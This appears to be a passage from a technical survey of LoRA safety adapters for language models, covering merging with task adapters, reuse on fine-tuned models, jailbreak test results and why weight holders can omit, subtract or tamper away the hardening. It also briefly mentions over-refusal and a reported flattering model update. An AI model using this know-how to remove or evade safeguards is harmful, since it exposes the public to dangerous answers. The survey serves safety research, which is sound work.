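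A plain mixture of the safety and task adapters lowered accuracy on the customer's task, so Ham and colleagues first reduce the overlap between them. They apply QR decomposition to the task adapter's B matrix. This gives a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1, covering every direction in which the task adapter can change the layer's output. They then remove a fraction γ of the safety update along those directions and average the two adapters:

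ΔWₛ′ = (I − γQQᵀ)ΔWₛ

W = W₀ + ½(ΔWₜ + ΔWₛ′).

Suppose that, for some prompt, the safety adapter would change a layer's output by 3 in a direction the task adapter also uses and by 4 in a direction it does not use. With γ = 1, these changes become 0 and 4. With γ = 0.1, the value Ham and colleagues chose, they become 2.7 and 4. The final average then halves both, to 1.35 and 2. The task adapter is also halved but otherwise unchanged. The method is designed to favour it, on the assumption that training with the buffer has kept harmful behaviour out of it.

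In the main test, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 900 school mathematics examples and 100 harmful ones. The harmful score is the share of answers to harmful requests that an automatic classifier flagged.

| Method | Harmful score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, no safety adapter | 75.2 | 68.4 |
| Buffer only | 18.0 | 75.4 |
| Buffer and safety adapter, plain average | 4.7 | 74.0 |
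| Buffer and safety adapter, Task Arithmetic | 12.4 | 70.9 |
| Buffer and safety adapter, TIES | 7.9 | 74.8 |
| Buffer and safety adapter, LoRA-LEGO | 6.4 | 74.2 |
| Buffer and safety adapter, QR method | 8.4 | 77.5 |

Task Arithmetic adds weighted updates, and LoRA-LEGO splits adapters into rank-one pieces and groups similar ones. The QR method had the best accuracy, but TIES, LoRA-LEGO and the plain average all produced fewer harmful answers. An operator who cared most about safety could reasonably prefer the plain average and accept a loss of 3.5 points in mathematics.

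The evidence that the projection itself causes the improvement is mixed. Removing a tenth of the overlap raised the harmful score from 4.7 to 8.4 and accuracy from 74.0 to 77.5. Removing all of it gave 8.7 and 76.2. If overlap were the main problem, removing all of it should have had a larger effect. The test has 1,000 mathematics questions, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and chance may explain part of the differences. However, the projection also raised accuracy from 74.1 to 76.4 in a separate comparison with no harmful training examples.

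The projection also depends heavily on a clean task adapter. When Ham and colleagues trained the task adapter on the contaminated data without the buffer, a plain average with the safety adapter gave a harmful score of 9.6 and an accuracy of 67.3. Adding the projection worsened both, to 21.8 and 56.6, because the task adapter had learned harmful behaviour and the method preserved it along with the mathematical skill. The projection therefore can't be relied on to help when a safety adapter is combined with a task adapter of unknown origin.

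Ham and colleagues also tested the combined adapters against jailbreaks, which the other three studies did not do. GCG had a harmful score of 3.1, compared with 74.7 after ordinary fine-tuning. Attacks that reword requests were more successful, with PAIR reaching 27.0 and TAP, a related tree search, reaching 20.0, down from 68.4 and 53.0. A safety adapter trained without adversarial attacks thus kept considerable resistance at half strength, but more than a quarter of PAIR's attempts still drew harmful answers. Its training may have made it strong enough to still work when halved, because it had to restore refusals in a model that the buffer had made compliant.

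The method's two main measures would also miss over-refusal. The safety adapter's training included ordinary questions with helpful answers, because training only on refusals made the model refuse everything. A high mathematics score shows that the model still answers mathematics questions, but it is little evidence that the model answers harmless questions that mention weapons or poisons.

### What was tested on hardened adapters

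These experiments differ in what the safety adapter learned and in whether anyone attacked the combined model.

| Study | Safety adapter's training | Jailbreaks tried on the combination | Over-refusal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Plain refusals | None | None |
| Gudipudi and colleagues | Plain refusals | None | 50 XSTest prompts |
| He and colleagues | Latent adversarial training, to lock skills | None, only on single locks | Accuracy on available skills |
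| Ham and colleagues | Refusals and ordinary helpful answers, in a model made compliant | GCG, PAIR and TAP | None |

None of the four combines an adapter trained to resist jailbreaks with a task adapter and then attacks the result. LOCKET trains its adapters to resist jailbreaks, but for a different purpose, and combines them only with one another. Evidence about dilution comes from plain refusal adapters. A hardened adapter might lose more of its effect when weakened, because jailbreaks start closer to the boundary between refusal and compliance than plain requests do. But it might also start with a larger margin, because its training included attempts to push the model across that boundary.

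Ham and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B whose weights had already been hardened by latent adversarial training. After they fine-tuned it on the same contaminated mathematics data, its harmful score rose to 74.0, compared with 75.2 for the model without that hardening. With Buffer and Reinforce the score was 3.1. The earlier hardening evidently gave almost no protection against a task adapter trained on harmful examples. The test did not include harmless task adapters, so the result is weaker evidence about them.

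### Testing the combination

A developer's results for a safety adapter apply to the model and adapter strength used in the original test. Adding a task adapter changes the model, so an operator needs to repeat the jailbreak and over-refusal tests on the exact combination that customers will use. Adapters that each pass a safety test alone can still produce an unsafe model together, so testing them separately can identify bad adapters but can't show that a combination is safe.

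Testing four versions of the model would make the results easier to interpret: the underlying model, the model with only the safety adapter, with only the task adapter, and with both. Each adapter should have the same strength alone as in the combination. If the safety adapter fails alone at 0.4, the operator should raise its strength. If it succeeds alone and fails only with the task adapter, the two are interfering, and a different task adapter or further training may work better.

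The tests also need a separate limit for each kind of failure. An operator might set a maximum for attack success, a maximum for refusals of harmless XSTest prompts, and a minimum for task accuracy. A combined average would let a good mathematics score offset lost refusals. The jailbreaks should include some that defeat the underlying model.

Ten task adapters used one at a time with a safety adapter make ten models to test. If customers can load any selection of the ten, there are 1,024. At *MIXAT*'s estimate of about a day per model for GCG, running that one attack on all of them would take almost three years of processor time. An operator can keep the testing manageable by accepting only a short list of combinations, with fixed strengths and a fixed merging method, but has to repeat the tests whenever a developer updates an adapter on the list.

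## Reusing a safety adapter on fine-tuned models

A safety adapter is portable if it still works on models that other people have fine-tuned from its underlying model. People often fine-tune open-weight chat models for their own tasks, and the resulting model may refuse fewer harmful requests than the original. One developer could train a portable adapter once, and everyone else could use it to repair their fine-tuned models.

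Adding a safety adapter to a fine-tuned model uses the same sum as combining it with a task adapter, except that the task update ΔWₜ is now whatever the fine-tuner changed. That update may cover every weight in the model, it may come without a training recipe, and the safety adapter's developer may never have seen it.

### Why harmless training data weakens refusal

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when no training example is harmful. *SafeMERGE* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on school mathematics problems raised its share of harmful answers to DirectHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests, from 5.0% to 27.8%.

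One possible reason, according to *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026), is that refusal depends heavily on the first few words of the answer. Whether a model opens with an apology or a solution usually determines whether it refuses. Fine-tuning on thousands of examples that start directly with the answer could therefore make refusals less likely for any kind of request. As an invented example, suppose the log-odds of opening with a refusal to some harmful request are 3, a probability of 95%. If training on mathematics lowers the log-odds by 2, the probability falls to 73%, and the model now complies about a quarter of the time.

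Researchers have also proposed that the model's internal representations drift during training, or that the task and safety require different changes to the same weights. These explanations are compatible, and the papers discussed here don't test which matters most.

How much fine-tuning weakens a model's safety varies a lot between tasks. Aliev and colleagues started from a Llama-3-8B chat model that answered 4.0% of their harmful test requests. It answered 8.6% after fine-tuning on competition mathematics and 41.7% after fine-tuning on science questions.

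Public fine-tunes vary even more. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) audited models from Hugging Face and scored their safety from 0 to 100. Eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 4.9 points lower than it on average, but almost half of that drop came from one model, the pre-trained version, which has had no chat training. Others were deliberately weakened. Four fine-tunes of Qwen3-1.7B were slightly safer than the original on average, but they scored 20 points lower on answering harmless prompts. An adapter that only adds refusals would make that problem worse.

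### Why matching shapes are not enough

Fine-tuning rarely changes the shape of a model's matrices, so the software will load the adapter without an error. But in each layer, the adapter's A matrix learned to detect certain features in the input, and its B matrix learned to write a correction that later layers would turn into a refusal. Fine-tuning can change both those features and how later layers respond to the correction.

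Han and Takahashi measured part of this change. For each model, they computed a "refusal direction", the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and compared it with the original model's. The cosine between the two directions, which is 1 when they coincide, ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 among the Llama models and from 0.71 to 0.98 among the Qwen models. At a cosine of 0.18, shifting the activations by 1 along the original direction shifts them by only 0.18 along the new one.

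But a high cosine did not guarantee a successful transfer. Han and Takahashi's patch raised one model's average score by 6.5 points despite a low cosine, and another's by only 0.1 despite a cosine near 1. Checking the shapes or this cosine therefore can't replace testing the patched model.

### One adapter with a few adjustable strengths

Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGene*, train one safety adapter for each chat model and reuse it on that model's fine-tunes. They first make a weakened copy of the chat model by fine-tuning it on 320 harmful examples. Then they attach a rank-64 LoRA adapter to the copy and train it to behave like the original, using

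L = L_safe + L_KL + 0.5 L_benign.

The first term rewards safe responses to harmful requests, the second rewards next-word probabilities close to the original model's on those requests, and the third preserves ordinary answers. Training starts from a weakened copy because the original already refuses most harmful requests, which would leave the adapter little to learn.

The second stage removes some of the adapter's layers. Wang and colleagues compare each layer's average activation size on harmful and harmless prompts, and keep the 70% of layers with the largest contrast. On Qwen2.5-7B, this worked better than keeping random layers, and keeping fewer than 70% made the model less safe.

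The third stage fits the adapter to a particular fine-tuned model. The matrices stay frozen, and training changes only one strength λ_ℓ for each remaining layer ℓ, or about 20 numbers for Qwen2.5-7B. It needs 64 harmful examples and 64 ordinary examples from the new task. The loss is

L = L_safe + 0.1 Σ(λ_ℓ − 1)² + 0.01 Σ|λ_ℓ| + 0.5 L_benign.

The squared term keeps each strength near its starting value of 1, and the next term shrinks strengths that contribute little.

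Wang and colleagues tested five chat models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned separately on four tasks: sorting news stories, judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes/no questions. SafeGene lowered the average attack success rate for all 20 model-task combinations. The average reduction ranged from 4.4 points on Llama-3-8B to 21.5 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

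The third stage, fitting the strengths, contributed little. On Qwen2.5-7B, one set of harmful requests succeeded 49.6% of the time after fine-tuning, 35.9% with the adapter added and every strength left at 1, and 34.6% after fitting. This is encouraging for reuse because most of the benefit came without fitting the strengths to the new model.

Task accuracy hardly changed on average, but GLM-4-9B gained 5.9 points at sorting news. It is unclear why a safety adapter would cause this gain. Excluding that result, accuracy fell by about 0.25 points on average. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the adapters make models refuse harmless prompts that look harmful, and accuracy at sorting news is a poor measure of this.

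### One direction for each model family

Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter (SDA) needs no gradient training. The software runs harmful and harmless prompts through the original chat model, takes the activations at the last position before the answer, and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. After scaling the difference to length 1, it has a direction v. The patch for a weight matrix W is

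ΔW = λv(vᵀW),

which has rank 1, so ordinary LoRA software can load it. In the main version each layer has its own direction, and the patch covers the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks. Extracting the directions for a small model takes one or two minutes on an older graphics processor.

In the original model, the patch strengthens a matrix's existing output along v. If that output is 5 and λ is 0.2, the patch adds 1. In a fine-tuned model, the same input might produce only 2 along v. The stored patch still adds 1 because Han and Takahashi calculated it from the original weights, so the result is 3. The patch restores part of the lost signal, provided the layer's input and the meaning of v have not changed much.

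They lowered λ when the model produced unusable text on a small set of test prompts. For versions with a single direction shared by all layers, they started with λ at 1 and had to lower it to 0.5 for one version on Qwen. The main version used 0.2 on the small models and 0.4 on the 8B and 27B models. This rule prevents broken output, but it doesn't optimize the tradeoff between harmful answers and over-refusal.

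On the Llama-3.2-1B group, the SDA patch raised the average safety score from 50.9 to 59.3, above the original chat model's 55.8, while the score for answering harmless prompts fell from 30.0 to 27.9. The trade-off was worse on four fine-tunes of the larger Qwen3.5-27B, where safety rose by 5.6 points but the harmless-prompt score fell by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5. RESTA, an older method that adds a much larger weight update, matched SDA's overall gain on the small Llama models. It improved safety less but raised the harmless-prompt score by 1.6 points.

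Some models also got worse, which the group averages don't show. Three of the eight small Llama models lost between 1.1 and 2.0 points on the mean of their scores for safety, cyber misuse, harmless prompts and general ability. Part of the cause was that many of the harmless prompts used to calculate v in the main version resembled harmful ones. Using ordinary instructions instead turned one model's loss of 1.8 points into a gain of 0.5. The same change helped a Qwen model overall but cut its safety gain from 4.6 points to 1.6.

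### Repairs that inspect each checkpoint

SafeMERGE and HyperSafe also reuse something that a developer prepares once, but they examine each fine-tuned model before deciding what to do.

SafeMERGE starts with a task adapter and a separate safety adapter for the same chat model. Djuhera and colleagues trained safety adapters on 100 to 2,500 examples and kept the safest. For each layer they take the difference between the chat model and its pre-trained version,

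V = W_chat − W_pre-trained,

as a record of what alignment changed. They then multiply the task update ΔWₜ by C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, where ‖V‖_F measures the overall size of V. This emphasises the part of the update that lies along directions alignment used. If the cosine between ΔWₜ and CΔWₜ is below a threshold τ, the method treats the layer as unsafe and replaces its update with

αΔWₜ + (1 − α)ΔWₛ.

Layers above the threshold keep their task update unchanged. With α = 0.7, an unsafe layer keeps 70% of the task update and receives 30% of the safety update. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75.

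Djuhera and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on school mathematics and medical questions, and later on three telecommunications datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, harmful answers on DirectHarm fell from 28.3% to 8.8%, below the original model's 11.3%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Results depended on the mixing method, as they did for whole adapters. With TIES instead of the weighted average, Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score fell from 78.4% to 56.7%, close to its level before fine-tuning. The researchers used the test sets to choose their settings, but a check on Llama-3.1 with separate tuning and test data gave similar results.

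HyperSafe leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a filter, a side network 3 to 4% as large as the model. The filter takes the model's activations as input and gives each prompt a score between 0 and 1. The software refuses prompts that score as harmful and lets the unmodified model answer the rest. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the filter's weights for each fine-tuned model from that model's average activations on 50 calibration prompts.

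Deployment needs no harmful examples, but it takes substantial preparation. For each test, Aliev and colleagues trained the hypernetwork on filters for 18 fine-tuned models, each trained with about 7,000 harmful examples, and then applied it to four models held out from training. Across 12 such tasks, harmful answers fell below 1% on both Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B. Filters written for LoRA fine-tunes also worked on four fully fine-tuned models.

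Because the filter can only block a prompt or let it through, any lost accuracy comes from blocking harmless prompts. On Llama-3-8B, news classification accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.6%, so the filter must have blocked at least 3.5% of the stories. Performance on Dolly, a set of general instructions, fell by a similar amount. Harmful answers rose from 0.05% to 4.88% when Aliev and colleagues left instruction-following datasets out of the hypernetwork's training.

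Aliev and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose filter not tailored to any fine-tuned model. It missed 6.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, 6.7% in HEx-PHI and 53.6% in BeaverTails, while HyperSafe's average miss rate for Llama-3-8B was at most 0.1% on each set. However, HyperSafe's filters had been trained on other BeaverTails requests, and the researchers didn't test a single shared filter trained the same way. Such a filter might have done nearly as well, so the results don't show that each model needs its own.

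### Results side by side

The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful for the original chat model, after fine-tuning and after repair, averaged over the models and tasks in each row. In the SDA rows, these percentages are 100 minus the reported safety score, and the last column shows general ability because the fine-tuned models had no common task.

| Method and models | Harm test | Original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Task score before and after repair |
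|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGene, 5 models, 4 tasks | Three prompt sets | 32.2 | 39.9 | 28.4 | 90.1, 90.1 |
| SafeMERGE, 4 models, 2 tasks | DirectHarm | 12.2 | 23.2 | 8.9 | 70.3, 71.0 |
| HyperSafe, Llama-3-8B, 12 tasks | BeaverTails | 4.0 | 22.4 | 0.1 | 69.3, 68.5 |
| HyperSafe, Qwen2-7B, 12 tasks | BeaverTails | 3.6 | 19.2 | 0.1 | 73.0, 72.8 |
| SDA, 8 Llama-3.2-1B models | Five prompt sets | 44.2 | 49.1 | 40.7 | 7.3, 7.3 |
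| SDA, 4 Qwen3-1.7B models | Five prompt sets | 36.0 | 35.3 | 31.8 | 22.0, 22.6 |
| SDA, 4 Llama-3.1-8B models | Five prompt sets | 35.4 | 34.0 | 32.8 | 23.1, 24.7 |
| SDA, 4 Qwen3.5-27B models | Five prompt sets | 45.0 | 47.3 | 41.7 | 43.0, 40.5 |

These figures are not comparable across methods, because the prompts, judges and fine-tuned models differ. Even when using the same judge, Beaver-dam-7B, on BeaverTails requests, Wang and colleagues reported a harmful-answer rate of 40.7% for the original Llama-3-8B chat model, while Aliev and colleagues reported 4.0%. The two groups used different selections of requests and may have generated the answers differently.

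Changing the judge can matter just as much. For fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Beaver-dam-7B marked about 43% of answers as harmful before SafeGene and 32% after it. On a sample of 2,400 answers, another judge, Qwen3.5-Flash, marked 80 (3.3%) as harmful before SafeGene and 11 (0.5%) after it. The rate fell under both judges, but the starting rate and the size of the drop differed. Han and Takahashi used a majority vote of three models, which all agreed on only 22.4% of items. On the small models, relying on one of the three could turn a measured safety gain into a loss.

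Wang and colleagues made the only direct comparison, applying SafeGene and SafeMERGE to the same Qwen2.5-7B models. Average attack success over two prompt sets fell from 47.5% to 33.8% with SafeGene and to 37.8% with SafeMERGE, with almost equal task accuracy. They ran SafeMERGE with its default settings, whereas Djuhera and colleagues had tuned it for each model, so part of the gap may come from tuning.

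### How far the adapters transfer

The evidence is strongest for reusing an adapter across tasks. One SafeGene adapter per chat model worked on four tasks, although all four have short answers from a fixed list. SDA's test was harder and more realistic because it used other people's fine-tunes, made for purposes ranging from writing code to calling external tools. SDA lowered the overall score of some of these models. SafeMERGE can reuse its safety adapter on a new task, but the layers have to be chosen again, and HyperSafe needs a new filter.

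Wang and colleagues present SafeGene as useful for models that companies keep updating as new data arrives. But they fine-tune each chat model only once per task, so their experiments don't show whether an adapter still works after a fifth or tenth update to the same model.

None of the four papers tests transfer between model versions, such as from Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues made separate adapters for Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, and Han and Takahashi extracted new directions for each original model. Transfer between architectures is even further from being achieved. SafeGene requires compatible layers, and even two sizes of Qwen2.5 have matrices of different shapes. HyperSafe's general method applies to several architectures, but each one needs a new hypernetwork and a new collection of fine-tuned models to train it on.

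### Restored refusals and jailbreak resistance

Restoring refusal only makes a fine-tuned model behave like the original chat model again, whereas hardening makes it resist jailbreaks that work on the original. A perfectly restored Llama3-8B would still fail against at least one of *MIXAT*'s attacks on 90% of requests, as the undefended original did.

Several repaired models gave fewer harmful answers than their originals. SafeMERGE did so on DirectHarm in six of eight cases, probably because its safety adapter had extra refusal training. But the tests of SafeMERGE, SafeGene and HyperSafe used direct harmful requests, and Djuhera and colleagues excluded jailbreaks. The SDA tests included 1,400 ready-made jailbreak prompts and some prompt injections, but the safety score averages these with three sets of harmful requests. Han and Takahashi ran no attacks that adapt to the patched model, such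 as GCG or PAIR. HyperSafe's filter may be especially vulnerable to such attacks, since an attacker could search for wording that lowers its score, as with the gate in CLEAR.

Buffer and Reinforce was tested against GCG and PAIR, but it requires control of the fine-tuning itself. None of the four portable methods started from an adversarially trained adapter. SafeGene's recipe would allow this, because a developer could use a hardened model as the one to imitate. The adapter might then transfer some of the jailbreak resistance to fine-tuned models, or it might copy only the refusals of plain requests in its training examples. To find out, a researcher would have to run the same adaptive attacks on the hardened model, on a fine-tune of the original, and on that fine-tune with the adapter attached.

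## Why anyone holding the weights can drop or cancel the adapter

Reusing or combining a safety adapter makes sense for someone who wants the model to refuse harmful requests. A weight holder who doesn't want that can run the model without the adapter, for reasons that have nothing to do with how well it works:

1. The hardening lies wholly in the adapter's update.
2. The weight holder has the underlying model or can get it.
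3. The weight holder controls what the software loads.
4. The weight holder can therefore run the model without the hardening.

The argument doesn't depend on attack success rates, the adapter's rank or its training loss, so it applies equally to an adapter that blocks every known jailbreak and to one that blocks hardly any. The conclusion is that anyone holding the weights can drop or cancel the adapter, though many will have no reason to.

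### What omission and subtraction recover

In the LoRA formula, W = W₀ + λ(α/r)BA, training never changes W₀. If the software doesn't load A and B, or sets λ to 0, every adapted layer keeps exactly its original weights, so the network gives the same next-word probabilities as it did before hardening. The weight holder needs no training data, computation or expertise to do this. Dropping a gated adapter or a policy patch is just as easy.

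Merging the adapter into the original weights W₀ gives W_merged = W₀ + ΔW, where ΔW is the adapter's scaled update. Anyone who has both the merged weights and the adapter can subtract ΔW to recover W₀, apart from rounding, as Hu and colleagues propose for switching between tasks. If the original model is public, anyone can download it instead, and can also subtract it from the merged model to get ΔW, again up to rounding, even if the developer never published the adapter.

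| What the developer published | Is the underlying model public? | How a holder gets the unhardened model |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter only | Yes | Run the original without the adapter |
| Merged weights only | Yes | Run the original |
| Merged weights and adapter | No | Subtract the adapter, up to rounding |
| Merged weights only | No | Neither omission nor subtraction works |

Subtraction also requires the right version of the adapter. If the merged file contains the update ΔW₁ and the published adapter is a later version, ΔW₂, subtracting gives W₀ + ΔW₁ − ΔW₂, a model that nobody has tested. This could happen with an early copy of AIM Intelligence's merged model. An auditor comparing the model with and without hardening should use the original weights, W₀, where possible.

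Merging the adapter into the weights keeps people from leaving it out by accident, but they can still choose a model without it. Gray Swan AI built its merged circuit-breaker model on a Llama 3 chat model that Meta had already released, so anyone who prefers the unhardened version can use that.

### Where the premises can fail

The first premise can fail if the developer keeps training after hardening. Suppose the developer merges the adapter and then trains all the weights on new data, which adds a further change F:

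W_final = W₀ + ΔW + F.

Someone who has the original can still run W₀, but loses everything the model learned in the later training, including any valuable skill in F. Subtracting only ΔW would leave W₀ + F, which may behave unpredictably because the model learned F with the hardening in place. F may also contain some of the resistance to jailbreaks, especially if the later data included refusals.

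Training in this order has a drawback for the developer too, because later training can weaken the hardening, as it did in Ham and colleagues' experiment with contaminated mathematics data. Hardening the model last avoids this but leaves an update that is easy to separate. A developer could mix hardening examples into the later training as well, but would then have to test the final model again.

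The second premise fails if the developer never releases the unhardened model. If a weight in the merged file is 0.0215, the original could have been 0.0200 with an update of 0.0015, or 0.0220 with an update of −0.0005, and nobody can tell which from the file alone. Knowing that the update has low rank isn't enough to identify the original either, because subtracting any matrix of that rank from the merged weights gives another possible original.

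Only the developer of a new model can keep the original private in this way. The Llama adapters and merged models discussed so far came from researchers hardening someone else's model, which was already public. Secrecy also depends on the developer's security. Bengio and colleagues report no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but warn that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Publishing several models built on the same hidden original would also weaken the secrecy, because the differences between the models reveal the differences between their updates.

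A developer can't make an original model secret again by withdrawing it after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts GPT-4o, which OpenAI hosts, with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month at the time of the paper. When outside testers found that a GPT-4o update was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It has no such option for gpt-oss-120b. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can still take a model down, which makes copies harder for casual users to find but does not stop determined ones.

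Keeping the original weights private stops someone who has the merged weights from leaving out the adapter or subtracting it, which are the easiest ways to remove the hardening. A hostile holder can still remove it by altering the merged weights.

The third premise fails if a company offers the model only as a hosted service. The company decides which files its servers load, and customers send prompts. The LOCKET system (He et al.) depends on this arrangement because its locks work only if customers can't access the adapters. A customer can't switch off the hardening unless the company has built that option into the service.

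Some services also let customers fine-tune a model without downloading it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes matching access to a model's capabilities, cites a study that removed the safety training from a closed model through its provider's fine-tuning service. The proposal adds that removal is much cheaper when the weights are public, and irreversible. A hosting company can inspect the training data, test the resulting model and close the account, whereas the developer of an open-weight model usually won't know that anyone has altered it.

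Casper and colleagues also discuss arrangements between hosting and open release, such as split deployment, in which the customer's device runs some of the model's layers and the developer's servers run the rest. The server has to keep something the model can't work without. Keeping only the safety adapter there would not help, because the customer would still have a complete model. Split deployment also slows the model down, since the device and server have to exchange data repeatedly as it writes. If the private part is small, attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers.

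The other options are locking a model to particular secure hardware and encrypting it so that it accepts only inputs prepared by the developer. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to suit niche uses at best. Existing encryption systems can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, while a small Llama model has eight billion. Casper and colleagues don't count any of these arrangements as open-weight releases, since the user can't run the whole model independently. The arrangements may be useful before a full release, but the third premise holds again once the developer publishes the complete weights.

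A developer could write software that won't start without the adapter, but anyone holding the weights can run them with different software. A developer could also release the weights under a licence that forbids removing the adapter. This may deter a company that wants to avoid a lawsuit, but it doesn't make the adapter any harder to remove.

### Omission and tampering

Someone who leaves out a jailbreak-hardening adapter normally gets an ordinary chat model that still refuses many harmful requests, as the original Llama-3 model did in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests. This model is easier to jailbreak than the hardened one, but they will often still need a jailbreak to get a harmful answer.

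The exception is an adapter trained on a pre-trained model that never learned to refuse. All the refusals then come from the adapter, so omitting it removes them. To predict the effect of omitting an adapter, a user needs to know whether the underlying model had its own safety training.

Tampering can go further than omitting the adapter and weaken the chat model's own refusals. It usually involves changing the weights, so it takes more effort than omission and produces a model that the original developer never trained. Comparing the model with and without the adapter measures only the effect of omission, so assessing tampering requires testing a model whose earlier refusals are also gone.

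*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 chat models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, on dangerous questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, before and after removing their safeguards. The original Llama-3 models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the biological requests, though the 70-billion-parameter model complied much more often. The altered models complied with up to 95%.

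The researchers tested the models' knowledge separately, using harmless multiple-choice questions on related subjects. Scores on the biology questions ranged from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed them. The safety training mainly affected whether the models would use their knowledge to help with a dangerous request.

Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied each model's knowledge score by its compliance rate to estimate its "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference between this estimate before and after removal. For example, take the knowledge scores of the smallest and largest Llama models, and suppose that both models comply with 5% of dangerous requests before removal and 95% after.

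| Knowledge score | Estimate with safeguards | Estimate without safeguards | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The gap is wider for the larger model because it can provide more knowledge once it complies. The measured gap also widened with model size in both families.

The estimate is rough. The multiple-choice questions have four options, so a model that guessed every answer and complied with every request would still score 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues also warn that the estimate will be too high if models answer dangerous questions less competently than harmless ones. One removal method made answers to harmless questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with smaller losses in larger models, while another left their quality almost unchanged.

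These results show that the ordinary refusals left when someone omits a jailbreak-hardening adapter can be weak protection against a weight holder willing to tamper. They don't measure how much resistance is lost by omitting the adapter, because none of these models had one.

Casper and colleagues report that, outside the laboratory, people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a search term for models with their refusals removed. That count may include several copies of the same model, and it doesn't show how many people use the models or whether the removal worked.

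Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards and upload the altered copy for others to use it. Bengio and colleagues are more concerned about highly motivated attackers, and point out that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But someone without the skill may only need to find and download an altered copy.

Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at best make removing them harder. Developers can try to do this through tamper-resistant training, which is meant to keep safeguards working after someone changes the weights.

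### A hosting provider, an honest developer and a hostile weight holder

A provider that hosts the model controls what its servers load, so it can attach the adapter to every request. Customers then have to get past the hardening with prompts alone, so jailbreak tests on the deployed model roughly measure how well the adapter protects the service. The provider can also add filters, monitor for misuse, ban accounts and replace the adapter when somebody finds a new jailbreak.

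Hardening protects the wider public less when the model's weights are public. A customer whose jailbreak fails on a provider's service can download the weights and, with suitable hardware, run the model without the adapter. If the weights were private, the customer would have to try another prompt or another model. Even with public weights, the adapter keeps the harmful answer off the provider's service, which matters for the provider's other users, legal position and reputation.

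An honest developer who builds a product on an open-weight model and wants it to refuse harmful requests could drop the safety adapter at any time. But the developer has good reason to keep it, since the product's users may try to jailbreak the model. The main danger for this developer is losing the protection by mistake, through a missing adapter, an incompatible version or a task adapter that weakens refusals.

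Starting from a model with no refusal behaviour can be a more serious mistake. *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) tested seven such pre-trained models. With adapters for particular subject areas added, attacks using harmful prompts succeeded 69.8% of the time. When the adapters' training also included safety data, the rate was 1.4%. The subject-area data contained nothing harmful, but it did not teach the models to refuse.

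An honest developer may also have a legitimate reason to remove or weaken the hardening. CBS News reports that when Hugging Face investigated an attack on its servers by OpenAI agents, safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked the company's attempts at reverse engineering. The company used open-weight models instead. This does not show that a safety adapter would have blocked the same work, but security researchers often need to ask questions that resemble an attacker's. A company that can run the model with and without the adapter can give the public the hardened version and a small team of investigators the less restrictive one.

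Open-weight models often pass through several developers before they reach a user, and each can keep, change or drop the adapter. If the first developer passes on only the model without the adapter, the next may never learn that a hardened version exists. Merging the adapter into the weights before release, or stating clearly that the adapter is required, can preserve the protection for people who want it, as long as each developer tests the version they pass on.

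Someone who holds the weights and wants harmful answers can simply leave out a separate adapter. If the adapter has been merged into the weights, they need at most one more download, provided the underlying model is public. They can then use a jailbreak that works on the ordinary chat model, tamper with its remaining refusals, or look for a copy that someone else has altered. The adapter may discourage a casual user who runs the first version they find and gives up when it refuses, but it can't be relied on to stop anyone more persistent.

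### Who benefits from a removable safeguard

A safety adapter is still useful to a company that downloads a model and offers it to the public, because the company doesn't want to bypass the safeguards and its customers can't remove the adapter from its servers. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that safeguards on open-weight models are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them. That is close to the truth for a hostile person who holds the weights, but much too strong for such a company.

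Casper and colleagues write that it is "very valuable" for developers to release filters and other safety tools alongside open-weight models, even though users can trivially disable them. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) likewise states that separate models that screen prompts and answers are useful in deployment but cannot prevent changes to the weights. A safety adapter works inside the model's calculations and a filter works outside them, but anyone holding the weights can leave out either one.

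The adapter's benefit to users who choose to keep it is a good reason to publish the adapter, but a much weaker reason to publish a dangerous underlying model. To justify releasing the model, the developer would have to show that its risk is acceptable even when people discard the adapter.

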